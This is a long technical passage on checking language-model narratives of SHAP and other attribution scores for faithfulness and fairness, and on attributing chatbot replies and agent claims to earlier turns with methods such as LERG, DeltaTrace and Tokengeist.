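Llama-3-8B gave "Exercise is unhealthy" almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions to make them unreasonable, perplexity fell for only five. But perplexity failed to catch assumptions that language models had written to justify false scores. These often had lower perplexity than the originals, probably because the models had made them sound natural. Perplexity also gave uninformative results for He and Martens, who dropped it.

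Even a working plausibility check can't show whether an added reason explains the model's prediction. Suppose the writer corrects both errors in the example but keeps "which suggests gaps in her knowledge". The narrative now passes on rank, sign and value, and the added reason is sensible. But the model's only input here is the number of failed courses, and the link it learned between past failures and dropping out might be due to lack of money. A SHAP table can't distinguish between these two explanations, and the word "suggests" hardly warns the reader that the writer supplied one of them.

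### Signs that writers change

The flipped sign in the example is modeled on a real error. In a case described by He and Martens, a student's lack of family support counted toward passing, but the writer presented it as a disadvantage.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues created such conflicts on purpose by reversing the signs and the order of the features in each table before giving it to the model that wrote the narrative. They then compared the narratives with the original table. A model that copied its input would get almost every sign wrong. At the usual error rate, about 4% of the signs should have matched the original by accident, but 15% to 31% matched, depending on the model, so the models had changed many of the signs back. In the student data they did this most often for past failures, where the reversed table implied that failing courses helps students pass.

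GPT-3.5's mistakes with negative word scores came from a simpler confusion between a minus sign and a negative film review. The errors here depend on what the writer expects of each feature. Because the researchers had falsified the tables in the experiment, the writer's changes happened to restore the truth. In real use, if a model had learned that failing courses helps students, somebody would need to know, and a writer that corrected the sign without saying so would hide the problem.

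### Revising until the check passes

A program can check a narrative and return errors for correction before anyone reads it. In He and Martens's system, a narrator writes the text, and an evaluator extracts its ranks, signs and values and compares them with the table. In the basic version, the narrator receives only a list of errors, such as a wrong value for the savings feature. A critic can add directions, such as moving a sentence, reversing an influence or correcting a number. Fixed rules generate these directions, and in one version a language model condenses them. Another agent can suggest style improvements. Without the style agent, the loop ends when the evaluator finds no errors or after two revisions.

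They started from 100 narratives about five datasets, and chose the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of narratives with at least one reported error changed as follows:

| Feedback to the narrator | At the start | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of errors | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Directions from fixed rules | 30 | 10 | 8 |
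| Directions condensed by a language model | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Condensed directions and style advice | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Rule-based directions and style advice | 30 | 22 | 25 |

The least informative feedback worked best. The narrator still had the SHAP table in its prompt, so Claude could usually look up the right answer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was less able to do this and ended with 14 faulty narratives when given the bare list, but only 5 when given the condensed directions. He and Martens judged the rule-based critic the best overall choice across the five language models they tested. It is also cheaper than a critic that needs a language model.

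The critic's directions sometimes missed the problem. One narrative described the features in the right order but introduced the least important one with "most critically", so the evaluator reasonably ranked it higher. The critic then told the narrator to reorder sentences that were already in order and to change nothing else, so the narrator left the text as it was. Given only a list of errors, the narrator was free to fix the wording.

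The style agent did harm because the order that reads best can differ from the order of the scores. For example, it suggested grouping the favorable factors together, which reads better but breaks the ranking. A system that adds a final step to improve the flow should repeat the check afterwards.

The evaluator itself made many of the remaining errors. It is hard to say whether a "slight" effect ranks above a "minor" one, and people might disagree too. He and Martens tried a majority vote among five models, which reduced Claude's reported failures from 3 to 1. Results got worse for DeepSeek, which interpreted difficult passages best but was now outvoted. Most models improved little more when allowed nine revisions instead of two.

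The same evaluator guides the revisions and measures the success rate, so the reported rates can include narratives that it wrongly marks as correct, and more revisions can't fix this. He and Martens inspected the narratives that the evaluator still flagged, but considered it impractical to check every narrative that passed by hand. They rely on the 2024 test, in which GPT-4o missed none of the shuffled tables. Having people check a random sample of the passed narratives would provide better evidence.

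### Grading the narrative as a whole

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler design, with GPT-4o as both narrator and grader. The narrator turns SHAP scores into prose, and the grader checks the narrative against the scores without extracting anything first. The grader marks accuracy as 0 or 1, completeness from 0 to 2, and fluency from 0 to 4, judging fluency by comparing the style with a few sample narratives from the user. A formula takes off points for length. If the total is too low, the system can withhold the narrative and show an ordinary chart instead.

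The grader agreed with people on 96% of 50 test cases for accuracy, and on 96% of another 50 for completeness. But Zytek and colleagues had adjusted the prompts on these cases until agreement reached at least 95%, so the figures are probably too optimistic for new material. Early versions of the grader often missed a wrong direction when the numbers were right, and needed an explicit instruction to check for it.

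Sample narratives improved the style but seemed to reduce accuracy. Without samples, every narrative passed the accuracy check, but with one handwritten sample only 82% did. Adding one or three more samples that the grader had already approved raised the average to 95%. However, the results by dataset for those same settings average only about 80%, so the recovery is doubtful.

Some of the apparent errors came from the grader. Every narrative in one set about computer files got zero for accuracy, probably because they used phrases such as "the larger file size" and the grader had no information about typical sizes. In another case, a narrative correctly reported that, according to the scores, broad gills and a lack of odor made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous, but the grader marked it wrong. Zytek and colleagues suspect that safety training made the grader, GPT-4o, cautious about mushrooms.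 It may also have rejected the claim because it was implausible, which would be the same fault that makes writers flip signs. A model has less opportunity to do this if it only extracts the claims and a program compares them with the scores.

Broader ratings of quality are even less informative about the scores. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, varied four design choices in 660 explanations of electricity forecasts: the forecasting model, the attribution method, the language model that wrote the text and the style of prompt. Some writers received SHAP scores, some received LIME scores and some received no scores at all. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then rated the explanations from 1 to 5:

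| Scores given to the writer | Accuracy | Clear to laypeople | Useful to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Only the difference in usefulness to experts was statistically significant, and it accounted for 2% of the variation in those ratings. The choice of writer accounted for 20% to 50%, depending on the criterion, and the style of prompt for 4% to 14%. Asking the writer to reason step by step made the explanations worse. Combining several drafts gave the best ratings, but they were only 0.09 points higher than with a plain instruction, and the method cost seven times as much.

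Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the language model writing the explanation matters more than the attribution method. This is true of the ratings, but "accuracy" here meant agreement with whatever information the writer had received, so a writer given no attribution scores could not misreport them. The result therefore shows that a language model can write a well-rated explanation of a forecast without any information about how the forecaster used its inputs. The details of the ranking deserve less weight, because all 660 explanations concern three weeks in one French household, and DeepSeek-R1, the top-rated writer, was also one of the two judges.

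### Differences between groups of people

Average error rates can hide who receives the errors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) studied 400 unfavorable predictions about loan applicants, employees, school students and law school applicants. The predictors never received protected attributes such as sex, age, race or health. One version of the prompt gave the writers these attributes and stated that the predictor had not used them. A second version withheld the attributes, and a third swapped one, for example by relabeling a girl as a boy. Any mention of a protected attribute therefore came from the writer, and the swaps showed whether the label changed the text.

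The five language models varied widely in how faithfully they described the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.6% of signs right, GPT-4.1 got 94.4%, and GPT-4o mini got only 71.2%. In 86% of sign errors, the language model presented a favorable feature as a reason for the unfavorable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors plausible falsehoods. In the German credit data, for instance, a credit history labeled "critical" counts in the applicant's favor, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly.

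These errors affected groups unequally even when the writer did not use group membership. Having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favor, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that little experience, so GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men. Younger employees had the same disadvantage, and relabeling them as older made almost no difference (34% against 32%).

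Some language models also invented problems when the scores showed none. In a third of the student cases, all three of the top features counted toward passing. Two Mistral models described some of these features as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". The study's design probably made this more common than it would be in practice, because it assigned students to remedial classes if their predicted risk of failing was as low as 10%. But a system with a cautious threshold would have the same problem, and an accurate narrative would have to state that the main factors were all favorable.

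Disclaimers also caused differences in coverage. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of law school applicants, 38% of its narratives for non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. Relabeling the non-white applicants as white reduced their share to 10%. The statement is true, so a check on rank, sign and value would pass it, but it used up part of the 250-word limit. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the model was given their race, and 28.0% when it was not.

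GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 27.9% of narratives for students in poor health and in 1.8% of those for other students. Almost half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome, which contradicted the prompt.

To measure tone, the researchers counted positive and negative words and divided the difference by the total, which gives a score from −1 to 1. GPT-4.1's narratives averaged 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls. Relabeling the girls as boys lowered their average to 0.36, which shows that the label caused the difference. The differences are small, however, the word list was designed for product reviews, and nobody has tested whether readers would notice them.

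Withholding the protected attributes removed most of the differences in coverage and tone, but not those in faithfulness. It also made one error more frequent with GPT-4o mini, which told employees with outside job offers that they had few offers in 20 of 38 cases without the attributes, compared with 6 with them. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 with the attributes withheld showed no significant differences between groups, and with 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed small ones.

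### When the table is wrong

All of these checks assume that the SHAP scores are correct. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, tested the scores in a system that explains credit decisions. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but put them in rather different orders (a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 means the same order). A narrative that matched one method's ranking perfectly could therefore match the other's badly. The sign of a feature such as income also varied between applicants, and the more common sign appeared in only 53% of cases. A writer that applied one general rule about income to every applicant would be wrong for almost half of them.

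Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, separated errors in the writing from errors in the numbers. They trained a small language model to give estimates about students and explain them, using examples from a larger system. Their explanations break an estimate into parts that must add up. A student's chance of going to college might be

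$$0.31 = 0.23 + 0.09 - 0.02 + 0.01$$

where 0.23 is the average, 0.09 comes from strong mathematics results, −0.02 comes from low family income and 0.01 is a remainder that the other terms don't explain. An audit then compares every narrative with its own breakdown, including whether it admits the remainder. On data from a national survey of American students, 98.8% of narratives passed, and none contained an invented number.

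Tracing every number is stricter than comparing ranks and signs because it also checks the sizes of the effects, but it can't detect a bad estimate. In simulations where Pan and colleagues knew the right answer, almost all the remaining error came from the statistical model that supplied the numbers, and the language model repeated that error in equally good prose. They conclude that fluency is no evidence of correctness. Passing an audit is no evidence that the numbers are right either.

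Some systems also give the writer material that the scores don't cover. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) explain predictions of death from heart failure using SHAP scores, a patient's clinical notes and general medical knowledge. Their narratives did better than the SHAP output alone on measures meant to reflect human judgment (0.807 against 0.558). A sentence drawn from the notes may be correct and useful to a doctor, but it can't explain the prediction if it concerns something the predictor never received. A check for such a system would have to record where each claim came from as well as whether it is accurate.

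### From rows to sentences and turns

The same check could work on chatbot replies and summaries if passages took the place of features:

| | Table | Sentence in a summary | Turn in a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rank** | Which feature mattered most | Which source sentence mattered most | Which earlier message mattered most |
| **Sign** | Raised or lowered the predicted probability | Made the summary sentence more or less likely | Made the reply more or less likely |
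| **Value** | The entry in the data | What the source sentence states | What the message said, and who wrote it |

In the summary about the closed bridge, the vote scored 1.8 and the shopkeepers' request scored −0.4. The lively explanation presented the vote and then the request as reasons for the summary. Its ranks are correct, since these two scores are the largest in absolute value, and it describes both sentences accurately enough. But its sign agreement is only 1/2 because the request's score is negative, so the check would catch the error that made the explanation false.

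Longer texts would need some changes. A table narrative covers a few features that the program has selected, but an explanation of a summary may mention three sentences out of a hundred. It makes more sense to compare the order of those three than their places in the full ranking, and to check separately whether the writer left out something important. Language models don't reliably follow even a simple instruction about how many sentences to select. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), a study of automatic ratings for lesson transcripts, found that models often returned more or fewer than the ten sentences requested, and that their selections agreed poorly with SHAP's.

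Values would be the hardest to check. A program can check that two numbers match, but a person or another language model has to judge whether "local shopkeepers had pressed the council" fairly describes a source sentence, and the model's judgment would be subject to its own predictions about what the sentence probably said. Exact quotations would make the comparison easier but the explanation somewhat harder to read.

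The sign also needs a clear reference point. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had to tell their writers which of two outcomes a positive score favored. In a conversation, an earlier message might make one sentence of a reply more likely and another less likely, so there is no sign to check if the explanation is only that the message "influenced the reply."

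## Explaining a single chat reply

LERG (local explanation of response generation) scores every word of a message against every word of the reply to show which parts of the reply the message made more or less likely. *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* (Tuan, Pryor and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for the small dialogue models of the time. Newer methods have replaced it, but its calculation is simple enough to do by hand, and the problems of putting its scores into words remain.

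### How LERG scores a reply

Most words in a translation correspond to a word in the original, but words in a chat reply often have no match in the message. If someone answers "How are you today?" with "Good. Thank you for asking.", the word "good" answers the question, but nothing in the question means "good". LERG therefore ignores the meanings of the words and measures how the probability of the reply changes when parts of the message are missing.

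To score message word $w_i$ against reply word $r_j$, LERG draws a random subset $\tilde{x}$ of the other words in the message. It computes the log-probability of $r_j$ with and without $w_i$ added to the subset, keeping the earlier words of the reply fixed. The score is the average difference over $m$ subsets:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\tilde{x}}\bigl[\log p(r_j \mid \tilde{x} \cup \{w_i\}, r_{<j}) - \log p(r_j \mid \tilde{x}, r_{<j})\bigr]$$

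Logarithms make the scores comparable across the reply. If one word's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and another's falls from 0.03 to 0.003, the first has the larger drop in raw probability, but the second has lost nine-tenths of its probability.

This version is called LERG_S because it resembles a Shapley value. A second version, LERG_L, resembles LIME. It also removes random words and calculates what fraction of the reply word's original probability is left for each shortened message. It then weights each message word so that the weights of the remaining words add up as closely as possible to that fraction.

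As a constructed example, suppose someone offers tea and the reply is "No, thanks", which we treat as one unit. The message has two parts, "would you like" and "tea":

| Parts of the message present | Log-probability of "No, thanks" |
|---|---|
| Neither | −6 |
| "tea" | −5 |
| "would you like" | −3 |
| Both | −2 |

Adding "would you like" first raises the log-probability by 3, from −6 to −3, and adding "tea" then raises it by 1. In the other order, "tea" still adds 1 and "would you like" still adds 3. The Shapley values are therefore 3 for "would you like" and 1 for "tea". They sum to the total change of 4, which makes the reply about 55 times as likely as with no message.

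The order in which phrases are added makes no difference here, so the Shapley values equal the leave-one-out scores. A verbaliser can truthfully write that the reply would have been about one-twentieth as likely without "would you like".

The parts of a message usually interact. Suppose that "tea" on its own did nothing and left the log-probability at −6. Then "would you like" adds 3 or 4, depending on which part is added first, and "tea" adds 0 or 1. The Shapley values become 3.5 and 0.5, which still sum to 4. But removing "tea" from the full message still lowers the log-probability by 1, which makes the reply 63% less likely. A verbaliser that treated the score of 0.5 as the effect of removing "tea" would report 39%.

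The difference can be much larger in practice. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asked language models to choose between two flights and computed the removal score and Shapley value of each word in the question. Removing a single price or travel time changed the answer by several times its Shapley value. The Shapley value was smaller because it also averages over versions of the question with few other words, where a price on its own means little. To state what would have happened without a phrase, the verbaliser must use the removal score.

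### Three required properties

Tuan and colleagues argue that scores for a reply should have three properties:

- *Unbiased approximation.* All the scores together should add up to the difference between the reply's log-probability with the message and without it, as 3 and 1 add up to 4.
- *Consistency.* If a message word always affects one reply word more than another, whatever else is in the message, it should have a higher score for the first.
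- *Cause identification.* If one message word always raises a reply word's probability more than another message word does, it should have the higher score.

They prove that LERG has all three. They say that Shapley values computed on raw probabilities have the last two, and that LIME has only the third.

The first property can fail in practice. The proof includes subsets of every size, down to the empty message, but in their experiments Tuan and colleagues changed at most half of the words, to limit the odd input that deletion can create. With a two-part message, this would mean removing only one part at a time. In the second version of the tea example, the scores would then be 4 and 1, which add up to 5 instead of 4. A verbaliser should check that the scores add up before writing that a phrase "accounts for 80% of the message's effect".

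### Removal, retention and readers' guesses

Tuan and colleagues tested LERG on a GPT-based model and DialoGPT, after training both further on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. They used 1,000 altered versions of the message for each explanation.

The *removal test* deletes the highest-scoring words and measures how much the reply's perplexity rises. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the reply a lower probability, so a good method causes a large rise. The *retention test* keeps only the highest-scoring words, and a good method keeps perplexity low. LERG_S did best on both tests, beating its closest rival, a Shapley-style average of raw probabilities, by 12.8% on removal and 5.1% on retention. LERG_L beat LIME by 2.2% on removal and 3.4% on retention.

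With LERG_S, the reply sometimes had a lower perplexity given only part of the message than given all of it. Some words must therefore have made the reply less likely, just as the shopkeepers' request made the summary about the bridge less likely.

These tests favor LERG somewhat. They measure the log-probability of a reply after deleting words, and LERG, unlike attention and gradients, computes its scores from almost the same measurements.

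The user study is more independent. Tuan and colleagues showed crowdworkers only the top 20% of the words in each message from 200 conversations and asked them to pick the right reply from four. Two of the wrong replies came from other conversations and one from elsewhere in the same conversation. In the practice question, workers saw "roses cost" and had to choose "They are only $20 a dozen."

| How the words were chosen | Right reply chosen | Confidence (1 to 5) |
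|---|---|---|
| LERG_S | 56.03% | 3.35 |
| Shapley-style, raw probabilities | 53.65% | 3.20 |
| LERG_L | 47.97% | 3.24 |
| LIME | 46.37% | 3.26 |
| Gradients | 42.52% | 2.97 |
| Attention | 34.75% | 2.81 |
| At random | 36.15% | 3.00 |

Workers who saw random words scored 36%, which is a fairer baseline than the 25% expected from blind guessing. Attention did no better than random words, while LERG_S did 20 points better. LERG_S's 2.4-point lead over the next-best method could easily be chance, since there were only about 600 judgments per method.

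The right answer in this study was the reply a person gave in the original conversation. In a test of simulatability, the workers would instead have had to predict what the model would write. Their success shows that the selected words are informative to people. If a model relied on a comma, a faithful method would select the comma, and the workers would do worse. *SyntaxShap* (2024), a later paper on a Shapley method for generated text, likewise found that faithfulness and intelligibility to people don't necessarily go together.

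### Whose reply the scores explain

LERG's scores in these experiments also concern the human-written reply. Tuan and colleagues chose that reply because one sampled from the model is only one of many the model could have produced, and errors can build up during sampling. But people who ask for an explanation usually want to know about the reply they got, including any errors.

The model would almost never have written the human reply itself. The GPT model's perplexity on DailyDialog was 12.35, so it typically gave each token a probability of about one in twelve. At that rate, it would produce a specific five-token reply about once in 290,000 attempts. The scores therefore justify writing "the phrase 'would like' made the recorded reply more likely according to the model", but not "the chatbot wrote 'thanks' because of 'would like'", because a human wrote the reply.

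This is easy to fix, because the formula works equally well with the model's own reply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score the reply this way, as do the newer methods below.

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that a score has no definite meaning until we specify five things: the quantity it measures, what stays fixed, which output it explains, how the model generates that output, and which parts of the text can receive a score. In one test, both the prompt and the model's own earlier words could receive scores. The earlier words received 29% of the total, and the user's question received 25%. The question had helped to produce those earlier words, so its lower share does not mean that it hardly mattered.

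LERG doesn't score the reply's own words, so it avoids that mistake, but it also leaves out indirect influence. If a message makes "No" likely and "No" then makes "thanks" likely, the score for "thanks" excludes the message's influence through "No". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* adds up influence along such paths, which matter even more when they run through earlier turns of a conversation.

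Nguyen also distinguishes computing a new probability for the original reply from generating a new reply. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, generate new replies and compare their wording with the original. This doesn't require access to probabilities, but chance affects the results. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the usual guarantees for Shapley values assume that the same input always gives the same output, which isn't true of a chatbot that samples its words. The wording of an explanation also depends on the method. It can state that the reply "would have been less likely" if it is based on new probabilities, or that the chatbot "would have written something else" if it is based on new replies.

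### What has replaced LERG

Shapley-style averages need many runs of the model. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needs only two forward runs and one backward pass. The first forward run computes the log-probability of the model's stored reply given the real prompt. The second computes it again with all the words under study replaced by a marker that normally ends a text. DeltaTrace then divides the difference, $\Delta F$, among those words.

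To do this, it works backward through the model's calculations. An ordinary gradient uses the slope of each operation at a single point. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs. If a quantity inside the model changed from $a_0$ to $a_1$ and the result changed from $h_0$ to $h_1$, the slope is

$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

When the model multiplies two quantities that both changed, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them. Each step preserves the total, so the final scores, which can be positive or negative, add up to $\Delta F$. A verbaliser can add the scores of single words to get a score for a phrase or sentence.

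On the model Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on a removal test in 10 of 13 task sets. On Qwen3.5-9B, it beat its main rival, FlashTrace, in 9 of 13. The test covered the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, which together are much longer than a DailyDialog reply.

But only the total comes from an actual deletion. Each word's share depends on the rules for splitting the total, so a score of 3 doesn't mean that removing that word alone would lower the log-probability by 3. Since an explanation mentions only a few phrases, a verbaliser could run the model once more without each one to measure its effect before writing "without this phrase".

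Other methods also try to account for interactions between words. *XPrompt* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) searches for a group of prompt words that jointly affect the whole reply. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha, 2026) adds a measure of how the model's sensitivity changes, which a plain gradient misses.

"Without" a prompt word can mean that the word is deleted, replaced with a fixed marker, or replaced with other plausible words. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the third meaning. They average over every token that could take the word's place, giving more weight to those that fit the rest of the prompt. A negative score then means that a typical substitute would have made the reply more likely.

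In one test, a small Llama model gave a garbled answer to a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched. Part of the word "Passage", which introduced the text, had a negative score. Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" made the answer clearer. The score was a useful clue to the problem, but it couldn't have predicted the new answer because it concerned only the probability of the garbled one.

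### From a dependence to a motive

LERG produces a grid of numbers, and Tuan and colleagues interpreted some of the grids themselves. In one, "thanks" in the reply was linked to "would like" in the message, and "No" was linked to the question mark. In another, "hot potato" was linked to "reduce the price of gasoline". A verbaliser could write:

> In the recorded reply, "thanks" depended strongly on the words "would like", and "No" depended strongly on the question mark.

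> The phrase "hot potato" depended strongly on "reduce the price of gasoline".

Tuan and colleagues go further, classifying the first example as "sociability" and describing the response as sensing the politeness of the message. The scores can't show this. The model may have learned only that "thanks" often follows "would you like", which would produce the same scores. Similarly, "the model knew that fuel prices are a controversial subject" is a guess about why the link exists.

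Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, use research on human explanation to describe the difference. People explain behavior partly by its causes and partly by the intentions and beliefs behind it, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". They explain models the same way. If a translation system always translates "doctor" as masculine, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs.

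Even a careful explanation may mislead readers. Schuff and colleagues note that people who see marked text tend to wonder who marked it and why, and may mistake the marks for a summary. The word "because" encourages the same kind of misreading, so "depended on" is safer.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a newer tool for explaining generated text. The tool gives a language model a heatmap and a summary of the strongest links, generated by fixed rules, and checks the finished explanation for faithfulness. A check against the attribution scores can catch a wrong link, but it would also have to flag any claim about what the model wanted, knew or felt to catch an invented motive.

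An explanation can also describe a change to the message that would have changed the reply. In *CELL your Model*, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) edit a prompt until the reply contradicts the original or becomes less helpful. In one example, a Llama model called political trends complex when the prompt asked about right-wing conservatism, but gave the opposite answer when the prompt asked only about conservatism. An explanation such as "If the message had left out 'right-wing', the reply would have been the opposite" is easy to understand and doesn't mention a motive. But it describes only one edit, and other edits might have had the same effect.

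A motive also implies a general pattern. A polite model should write "thanks" after other polite offers, so testing the claim would take many messages with different wording. Mohammadi's flight experiment shows how unreliable a single case can be. Changing "costs $200" to "costs only $200" raised one model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, as a marketer would expect. But across 1,024 slightly different wordings of the question, the same change raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248.

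The Shapley values for the original question were no better evidence of a preference. The two prices and two travel times together received only 11.2% of the credit, and the most influential part of the prompt was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer "A or B". A verbaliser that left out the instruction as uninteresting and mentioned only the price would make the answer look like a customer's choice.

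## Tracing a claim through a long conversation with tool calls

Scoring one message against one reply works for a short exchange. But an agent, a chatbot that can use tools such as databases and booking systems, may write a sentence after dozens of turns, many of them its own. Checking that sentence requires knowing where its information entered the conversation. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces the information back to something the user wrote by scoring the sentence, then the earlier reply it drew on, and so on.

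### A refund promised in turn 28

Their main example is a customer-service conversation about cancelling a flight. These are the turns that matter:

| Turn | Who wrote it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Passenger | A user ID |
| 9 | Tool | A record with an insurance field, which the agent reached through lookups that began with the ID |
| 23 | Passenger | A health reason for cancelling |
| 24 | Agent | A decision about whether the passenger qualifies for a refund |
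| 27 | Tool | Confirmation of the cancellation |
| 28 | Agent | "your travel insurance will provide a full refund" |

When Tang and colleagues scored all the earlier turns against this claim in one pass, the cancellation notice in turn 27 ranked highest, though it contains nothing about insurance. The pass missed both things the passenger had provided, the health reason and the ID.

### Repeating the scoring

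Tokengeist can use any attribution method that scores pieces of text. The simplest version averages the attention weights over all of a model's layers and heads. The procedure has five steps:

1. Score every sentence in the earlier turns for its influence on the claim.
2. Give each turn $T_k$ the score of its strongest sentence, $\hat a_k = \max_{s_i \in T_k} a_i$.
3. Keep the three turns with the highest scores.
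4. Continue from each of them according to who wrote it. A user or system turn ends the trail. An agent turn becomes the next text to explain, so return to step 1. From a tool result, go to the agent turn that called the tool and continue there.
5. Stop after eight links at most, then prune the weak ones.

Tool results need their own rule because the model didn't write them, so there are no attention weights from writing them to use for tracing. We already know which call produced each result.

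Pruning keeps a link only if its score is at least 85% of the strongest score from the same turn. If three links score 0.10, 0.09 and 0.04, the cut-off is 0.085, so pruning removes the third. A fixed cut-off would work badly because typical attention scores are tiny and vary from one part of a conversation to another.

In the refund example, the first pass gives the same scores as before, so turn 27 still ranks highest. But the trace then continues from the notice to the call that produced it, and from any other turn that scored nearly as high. It reaches the agent's decision in turn 24, then the health reason and the insurance record, and finally the user ID.

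The first pass explains only the selected claim, while later passes explain whole turns. If turn 24 had also confirmed a seat number, the trace could include the source of the seat number, which has nothing to do with the refund.

### Why one pass misses the source

When the agent writes turn 28, turn 24 already contains the conclusion about the refund. The model can copy it from there without attending to the passenger's illness again. Tang and colleagues call this *provenance collapse*.

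Deletion has the same problem. If we delete the health reason and recompute the probability of the claim, the probability may hardly change, because turn 24 still contains the conclusion. Deleting either of the two sentences about cracks in the bridge likewise had little effect because the other remained. Here, however, the agent would probably not have written turn 24 without the health reason. To measure that effect, we would have to delete turn 23 and let the agent continue from there, and the passenger's later messages might then no longer fit.

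### How well repetition works

Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, a benchmark of 3,970 claims (called target spans) from 685 conversations. Of these conversations, 109 come from ConFETTI, a collection of dialogues about tasks such as banking and hotel bookings. The other 576 come from TauBench, where GPT-4.1 played an airline or retail agent. Each claim has a reference graph of the turns it is based on. The longest path from a claim to a source averages 3.6 links in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench.

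The experiments tested four small open models. *Source recall* is the share of the original sources that a method finds. With averaged attention, source recall rose from 11–38% in one pass to 82–94% with repeated scoring, depending on the model and dataset.

Source recall doesn't penalize irrelevant turns, though, and a method that returned the whole conversation would score 100%. The graphs that Tokengeist built for TauBench averaged about 18 turns, in conversations that averaged 27. Pruning probably removes some of these before the test, but a stricter measure is still useful. The F1 score for links combines the share of correct links that the method finds with the share of its links that are correct. These are the averages over the four models:

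| Averaged attention | Source recall, ConFETTI | Source recall, TauBench | F1 for links, ConFETTI | F1 for links, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 33.7% | 15.4% | 38.4 | 18.8 |
| One pass, plus links from tool results to calls | 52.0% | 16.2% | 56.7 | 30.4 |
| Repeated scoring | 91.9% | 86.9% | 70.3 | 52.5 |

The middle row is a control, since the rule about tool results needs no model and anyone could add it to a one-pass method. The rule accounts for over half of the improvement in links on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. Finding the sources on TauBench requires repeated passes, and the rule hardly helps with that.

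Another control replaced attention with a search for text of similar meaning, which doesn't examine the language model. Repetition raised its source recall by 22 points on ConFETTI, to 80.7%, and by 37 points on TauBench, to 76.5%. Its F1 for links reached only 37.4 on ConFETTI and 14.7 on TauBench. A method can therefore achieve high source recall without any information about what influenced the model.

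Repeated scoring with *ContextCite*, which scores by deletion, reached F1 scores for links of 65.8 and 48.6, close to those with attention. So the gain doesn't depend on attention, but deletion took about 70 seconds per claim on TauBench, compared with one or two for attention.

It is less clear how much of the problem comes from intermediate turns and how much from distance, since language models also use distant text less reliably. On ConFETTI, one pass found 65.0% of the sources that were one link back and within four turns. The rate was 29.9% for sources two or three links back and within four turns, and 31.8% for sources one link back but at least ten turns away, so the two effects look about equal. Tang and colleagues conclude that links matter much more, but they rely on sources at least four links back within four turns, a group they call too small to interpret. Repeating the pass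 should help with both, because each new pass starts closer to the source.

Claims with several sources, like the refund claim, were the hardest. Link F1 on these claims averaged 52, compared with 23 for one pass. Tokengeist was also weak at finding the exact words within a turn, with F1 scores of 46.9 on ConFETTI and 35.6 on TauBench. This is partly because it returns the full text of each turn it traces, which lowers its score. But this also matters to readers, because a booking record can be long and they want to see only the relevant field.

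*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores single tokens so that a user can look up the source of a number or a name. The method could search within a turn that Tokengeist has found. However, its Shapley values describe a separate predictor that guesses each word of the answer from similar passages in the source, so they are better evidence of where a number or name appears than of what influenced the model.

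### Two explanations of the refund

Tokengeist produces a graph, but a verbaliser could easily put it into words. From the one-pass scores, it might write:

> The agent's promise of a refund drew mainly on turn 27, in which the booking system confirmed the cancellation.

A passenger can't learn from this explanation whether the refund is really due, because turn 27 would read the same with or without insurance. The explanation is still fluent and faithful to the scores. It names the top-scoring turn, describes it correctly, and can't get a sign wrong because attention is never negative. It would pass the checks on rank and value that researchers use for tables.

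From the traced graph, the verbaliser could write:

> The promise of a refund goes back to turn 24, where the agent decided the passenger qualified. That decision drew on the passenger's health reason (turn 23) and on a record with an insurance field (turn 9), which the agent found using the ID from turn 3. The cancellation notice (turn 27) also scored highly, but it contains nothing about insurance.

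Now the passenger can check the record and the stated reason. The explanation also shows the step where the agent made a judgment, the one most likely to contain an error.

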